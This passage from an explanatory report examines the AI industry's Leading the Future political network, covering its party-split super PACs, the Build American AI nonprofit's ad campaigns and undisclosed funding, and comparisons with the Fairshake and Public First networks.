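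LTF also spent a smaller sum, $800,000, in Kansas to support Ty Masterson, the state senate president. He won the Republican primary for governor in August 2026. Jenkins does not name the committee that paid.

### Build American AI's campaign for national rules

Build American AI, the network's issue advocacy group, became public in October 2025. It planned to promote the industry's agenda in Congress and the states. A person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring.

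Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, was vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory, the firm founded by Zac Moffatt, the network's Republican leader. Leamer earlier advised Ajit Pai when Pai chaired the Federal Communications Commission. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that Leamer is also a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that a watchdog has traced to the Koch political network.

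In late November 2025, the group began a $10 million campaign of television, digital and social media ads for what Leamer called a "uniform national approach to AI," according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. At the time, Republicans in Congress were trying to revive the moratorium on state AI laws, either as its own bill or as part of the annual defense bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal framework to override state AI laws, and the group praised it.

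### Recruiting supporters through ads

Build American AI says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and LTF's leaders later put the number at close to a million. The group gathered them mostly through advertising, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. Data from Google and Meta showed that by early March 2026 it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people for their contact details, or roughly a dollar per supporter. The ads invited people to help the U.S. "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home.

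The supporters appear to be real people, but giving an email address is weak evidence of strong support. Some may also have misunderstood what they were joining. One ad said "Congress must act now," which could attract people who want tighter regulation, but the group's template letter asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations." The group has never specified in detail what its national standard should contain. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the list "vaporware." He is a direct competitor, but the group did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

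A list like this can be useful even if few people on it ever take action. The model is Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. It graded candidates on their crypto policies, organized local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol. According to Transformer, few of these supporters became effective organizers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands as the wishes of a few executives.

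### The data center campaign

In August 2026 Build American AI announced a campaign about data centers, an issue on which the industry was losing public support. Moore reported that polls showed three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home. The campaign of ads, research and local organizing would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027.

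Data centers were already an election issue in all three states. In Kansas, candidates for governor in both parties' primaries had debated a moratorium on building them. The subject had also become prominent in Ohio's close Senate race between Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown, and in Wisconsin's race for governor. OpenAI had a direct interest in two of the states because it planned a very large data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin.

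The group defended data centers without calling for unrestricted building. One of its social media posts began "Data centers are not evil" (quoted in Ecarma, 2026, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*). But it also said that construction must benefit communities first, and it praised Texas governor Greg Abbott for wanting companies to pay for the infrastructure they use. Abbott had paused new approvals for grid connections until the state completed an audit.

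The group told Axios that for now it was focusing on issues rather than particular races. That distinction matters for its tax status, but it was a narrow one because the campaign began nine weeks before the election, in states where candidates were arguing about the same subject. In Kansas, LTF had just helped one of the candidates for governor win his primary.

The group planned for its super PAC, Building the Future, to support both state and federal candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists spending by the super PAC only for Senator Darline Graham, but that total covers only federal races. Any money the super PAC gave to state candidates or committees would appear in its periodic reports.

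The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, was already running similar ads. Since 2024, it has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Moore treats the coalition as separate from LTF.

### Where did the nonprofit's $50 million come from?

The parent super PAC supplied very little of the cash that Build American AI held in August 2026. Leading the Future's report for 2025 shows one donation to the nonprofit, of $500,000 on October 9. That is a tenth of the $5 million that NOTUS reported and one percent of the nonprofit's cash in August 2026. The parent gave it nothing in the first quarter of 2026, and its accounts rule out a large gift in the second.

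LTF said that it and its affiliates, including the nonprofit, raised $125 million in 2025. The federal committees reported raising $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). So about $74 million of the claimed fundraising was outside the federal reports, but only about $20 million of the network's year-end cash was outside them.

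The missing $54 million had either been spent or not yet been paid by donors. The nonprofit's one announced campaign cost $10 million, so pledges probably made up much of the difference. If the $20 million belonged to the nonprofit, its cash grew by $30 million between January and August, even as it paid for ads. Unnamed donors must have supplied most of that. They could be the same people who fund the super PACs, or AI companies that prefer not to appear on an FEC report, but public information doesn't show who they are.

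Published accounts of the group's finances have relied on its own statements and the parent's FEC reports. Its tax returns will add only a little, since the public versions omit donors' names. If the group uses the calendar year, its first Form 990 covers just the last months of 2025. The return for 2026, which should show most of the $50 million, is not due until May 2027, or November 2027 with an extension.

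### Allegations about covert online activity

Critics accuse the network of hiding its role in some online messages. The most serious accusation came in June 2026 from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and concerns "Jonathan Doomer," an X account that posed as an opponent of AI. According to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page that urges politicians to refuse LTF's money, the accusation is that LTF ran the account to discredit activists and that the account called for political violence.

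The accusation may be true, but QuitGPT is a weak source for it. The group organizes a boycott of ChatGPT, its only evidence is a link to the Midas Project's post, and it includes no reply from LTF. It also says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, although neither OpenAI nor Palantir is among the parent's reported donors.

QuitGPT also says that LTF funds Acutus, a news site whose reporters are allegedly AI programs, but the linked article's title says only that the super PAC "appears to be using" the site. QuitGPT also cites a Wired story about payments to TikTok influencers who warned of an AI race with China. Build American AI's recruitment ads had a similar theme, promising to help "beat China."

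Paying influencers is legal, and what viewers learn about the payment depends partly on which organization makes it. A super PAC must put a disclaimer on its paid online ads and report the expense, though it may name only a contractor in the report. A nonprofit doesn't need a federal election disclaimer on a paid post about China if the post mentions no candidate and doesn't ask for contributions. It lists only its five highest-paid contractors on its Form 990, so a payment to an individual influencer would probably never become public.

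## Why was the network built this way?

The organizers have explained why they support candidates of both parties, but they have said little about why this takes several committees. They addressed the structure most directly in their launch announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted, saying that the mix of super PACs and nonprofits would give the network "maximum flexibility" in 2026 and later elections. Super PACs and nonprofits follow different rules, so using both could add flexibility, but that does not explain why the election work needed a separate super PAC for each party.

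### The stated aim of a coalition

The announcement called LTF the AI industry's first "comprehensive, bipartisan effort" to elect friendly candidates. When the network later endorsed the House Democrats Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, Josh Vlasto said it was working with both parties because it wanted a "broad coalition" of policymakers who would pass a national framework for AI, according to Axios' *Scoop: Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. All three Democrats had said AI needs regulation. In April 2026, Vlasto and Zac Moffatt told Axios they would choose candidates by their commitment to such a framework.

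This reason is plausible because supporters of a national law probably need some Democratic votes, and they need allies in place whichever party controls Congress. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws died in the Senate after members of both parties opposed it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Republicans have since failed several times to override state laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). But a single super PAC could have supported candidates of both parties.

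Vlasto and Moffatt also described the network as a defense, telling The Wall Street Journal at the launch that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that LTF would be "the counterforce." Well-known researchers supported stricter rules at the time, but the Public First network formed only after LTF did.

### The Fairshake model

LTF's structure closely follows that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. That network's lead super PAC, also called Fairshake, funds Defend American Jobs for Republican races and Protect Progress for Democratic ones. Citation Needed's *FairShake* also lists an affiliated 501(c)(4), the Cedar Innovation Foundation, which runs issue ads and does not name its donors. Cedar shares a spokesman with Fairshake but denies any formal connection, whereas LTF openly counts Build American AI as an affiliate.

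In the 2024 cycle, the three crypto super PACs made $133 million in independent expenditures, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025). Defend American Jobs spent $57.8 million, Fairshake $40.7 million and Protect Progress $34.5 million. CNBC's figure of $200 million is close to Fairshake's total disbursements, which include its transfers to the other two.

Fairshake's strategy was to make opposing crypto dangerous for politicians. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, lists three of its targets, all of whom lost: Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio ($40 million), the California Senate candidate Katie Porter ($10 million) and Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York ($2 million). Fairshake's money may not have decided each race, but Piper thinks the results probably made many other candidates wary of proposing crypto rules. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins,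 which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value.

Fairshake and LTF share people as well as a plan. Vlasto speaks for Fairshake and co-leads LTF, which is why Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, says the "same operatives" are running both campaigns. Build American AI's legal president, Jill Barclay, was treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians skeptical of crypto, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. She is also a former managing director of Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm.

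Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both LTF and Fairshake, and seems to have added LTF while continuing to support Fairshake. Citation Needed's records show that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Fairshake another $23.8 million in December 2025, four months after LTF's launch. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) suggests instead that the firm has shifted its priorities from crypto to AI.

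LTF copied Fairshake's design, but that doesn't explain why Fairshake chose it. The companies behind Fairshake refuse to discuss how it was formed, according to *Fairshake: Crypto Titans Use Old-School Dollars to Turn Tide in Congress*.

Piper doubts that the model suits AI. She argues that Fairshake succeeded because few voters pay attention to crypto, whereas many are starting to care strongly about AI. She wrote just before Alex Bores lost his primary, so her claim that LTF's plan had already failed was premature, but her point about voters' attention does not depend on that race.

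### What the party split achieves

Citation Needed says that the split lets Fairshake back candidates in both parties' primaries while presenting itself as nonpartisan. The law does not require separate committees for that, so any advantages the split has are practical. In 2024, Fairshake's lead super PAC itself supported House candidates from both parties, including the Republican Dusty Johnson and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, according to FactCheck.org's *Fairshake*. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* lists the committee's party as "Dem & Rep."

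The clearest reason is advertising. In a district that one party dominates, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so an outside group has to persuade that party's voters. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the network made opposite appeals. In ads that didn't mention AI, Think Big told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

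A campaign ad has to name the committee that paid for it. If one super PAC had run both ads, McAdams's opponents could have shown Democrats the same name on an ad praising a MAGA warrior. Using two names makes the contradiction harder to notice. The link between the super PACs is still not hard to prove, because the parent's transfers are in its FEC reports and, as Campaign Legal Center points out, the two websites have nearly identical mission statements. Each promises to back candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision," and they differ mainly in the party they name.

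The split may also help with hiring, because consultants are under pressure to work for only one party. A Democratic firm that works for Think Big can truthfully say that its client supports only Democrats. There is little evidence on whether the split helps in this way, because almost all the payments go through Lantern and Summit Ridge, the two Delaware companies. Fairshake's experience suggests that strict separation isn't necessary. Vlasto has said of that network, "We have consultants and advisors on both sides of the aisle."

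Separate committees also let donors fund only one party's candidates. Ron Conway, who gave to Think Big, backed Kamala Harris in 2024, while Joe Lonsdale, whose company gave to American Mission, is a vocal Trump supporter. These gifts make up only about 1 percent of the money that outside donors gave the federal super PACs, and the largest donors funded both sides, so this advantage has mattered little so far.

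### Public First puts a nonprofit at the top

The rival Public First network also has party-specific super PACs, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Koltai found that their ads also seemed to support or criticize Trump depending on the audience. The two networks have opposing views on AI rules but chose the same arrangement, which suggests that its appeal has more to do with campaigning than with policy.

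The biggest difference between the two networks is that LTF's main funding body is a super PAC, while Public First's is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action. By Koltai's count, the nonprofit gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to a third super PAC, the bipartisan Public First PAC.

| | Leading the Future | Fairshake | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
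| Aim | Light, national AI rules | Crypto-friendly rules | Stricter AI safety rules |
| Main funding body | Super PAC | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Protect Progress | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defend American Jobs | Defending Our Values PAC |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Build American AI | Cedar Innovation Foundation, which denies a formal tie | Public First Action |
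| Original donors to the party super PACs | Mostly public | Mostly public | Mostly undisclosed |

Anyone can trace the money for a Think Big ad through the parent super PAC to the original donors, but most of the money for a Jobs and Democracy ad can be traced only as far as Public First Action.

Anthropic chose to announce its own gifts to Public First Action, which Koltai puts at $40 million, but those announcements do not show who paid for the ads. At least $20 million of the money came with the ban on election use. If the same ban covered the rest, the $24.3 million that the nonprofit gave its super PACs came from other donors. Brad Carson, one of the network's leaders, told CNBC that those donors include employees of OpenAI, Google and X, but the nonprofit does not publish a list. Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly by covering educational work, which would have left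 more of the other donors' money for elections.

Some donors to Public First are publicly known because they gave directly to a super PAC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also contributed, according to Axios.

### Do the layers hide the money?

Critics say LTF was structured this way to give a few donors influence over both parties. Brendan Fischer of Campaign Legal Center told Transformer that megadonors were using their money to pressure candidates "in both parties to fall in line" with the industry's agenda. Public Citizen calls LTF and Fairshake "corporate supremacist" super PACs because they put their backers' interests above either party. It says online betting companies have copied the approach with a super PAC called Win for America. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*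 (2026) traces the approach to decades of political spending by oil and drug companies.

The network's organizers and critics agree that it works within both parties to get the AI laws its backers want, but they disagree about whether that is a legitimate coalition or a way to buy policy.

The other explanation is that the network was built this way to conceal its finances. Campaign Legal Center's FEC complaint accuses Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they pay and calls Build American AI a "dark money" group.

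The comparison with Public First is the strongest evidence that the network wasn't built to hide the super PACs' donors. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans could have stayed anonymous by giving to a nonprofit and letting it fund the super PACs. Instead, they gave $75 million in publicly disclosed donations. The publicity may even have helped them, since a threat to spend heavily against unfriendly candidates works only if politicians know about the money.

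That reply does not answer the complaint about payees or explain who funds Build American AI, but dividing the super PACs by party did not cause either problem. A single super PAC could also have paid its vendors through a Delaware company, and the nonprofit's donors would be just as hard to identify.

### Anger from both parties

The White House objected to the two-party approach within two months. In October 2025, an official told NBC News that no group run by "Schumer acolytes" would have the president's blessing, referring to Vlasto's former job with Senator Chuck Schumer. The official added that the group's donors "should think twice." Techstrong.ai's *White House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC* explains that LTF had launched without consulting the administration, which feared that the money would help Democrats gain the three seats they needed to win back the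 House.

The quarrel was more about party than policy. Fortune had reported at the launch that LTF's position would mostly match that of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto.

LTF's later spending favored Republicans. About half of its independent expenditures supported them, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the other 22 percent opposed Bores. Fairshake's spending in the 2026 cycle was similar, with 48 percent for Republicans, 20 percent for Democrats and 23 percent against Democrats, by Citation Needed's count.

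Despite the warning, Andreessen Horowitz gave to LTF again four months later. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., according to Public Citizen. But LTF did not become the industry's only political "center of gravity," the role it had hoped for in its launch announcement. By April, Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that Sacks backed, was planning to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose which ones to help.

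On the Democratic side, critics objected to the donors' ties to Trump. On April 15, 2026, 14 advocacy groups, including Common Cause and Friends of the Earth, asked five House Democrats to reject LTF's support. Their letter, which Tech Oversight (2026) published, went to Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The groups called LTF's funders "Donald Trump's biggest backers" and did not mention Think Big. The separate Democratic name did not protect these candidates from the charge of accepting help from Trump's allies.

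Bores used the network's opposition in his campaign. In *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), he called the spending against him "a credential" and said he welcomed it. Democratic organizers also founded a super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to support strong AI safety rules and fight what they saw as billionaires' attempts to buy elections. The group had only about $400,000 at the end of June.

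At its spring 2026 meeting, the Democratic National Committee passed a resolution on outside spending in general, condemning "the influence of unregulated dark money in Democratic primary elections," according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The resolution does not stop anyone from spending. Some Democrats want to go further. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, proposed that every 2028 presidential candidate pledge to have no super PAC spending in a Democratic primary. Senator Ruben Gallego warned against giving up such money in general elections while Republicans still use it.

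If "dark money" means money from undisclosed donors, the resolution fits Jobs and Democracy PAC better than Think Big, whose main funders are publicly known. Khanna's pledge would cover both PACs.
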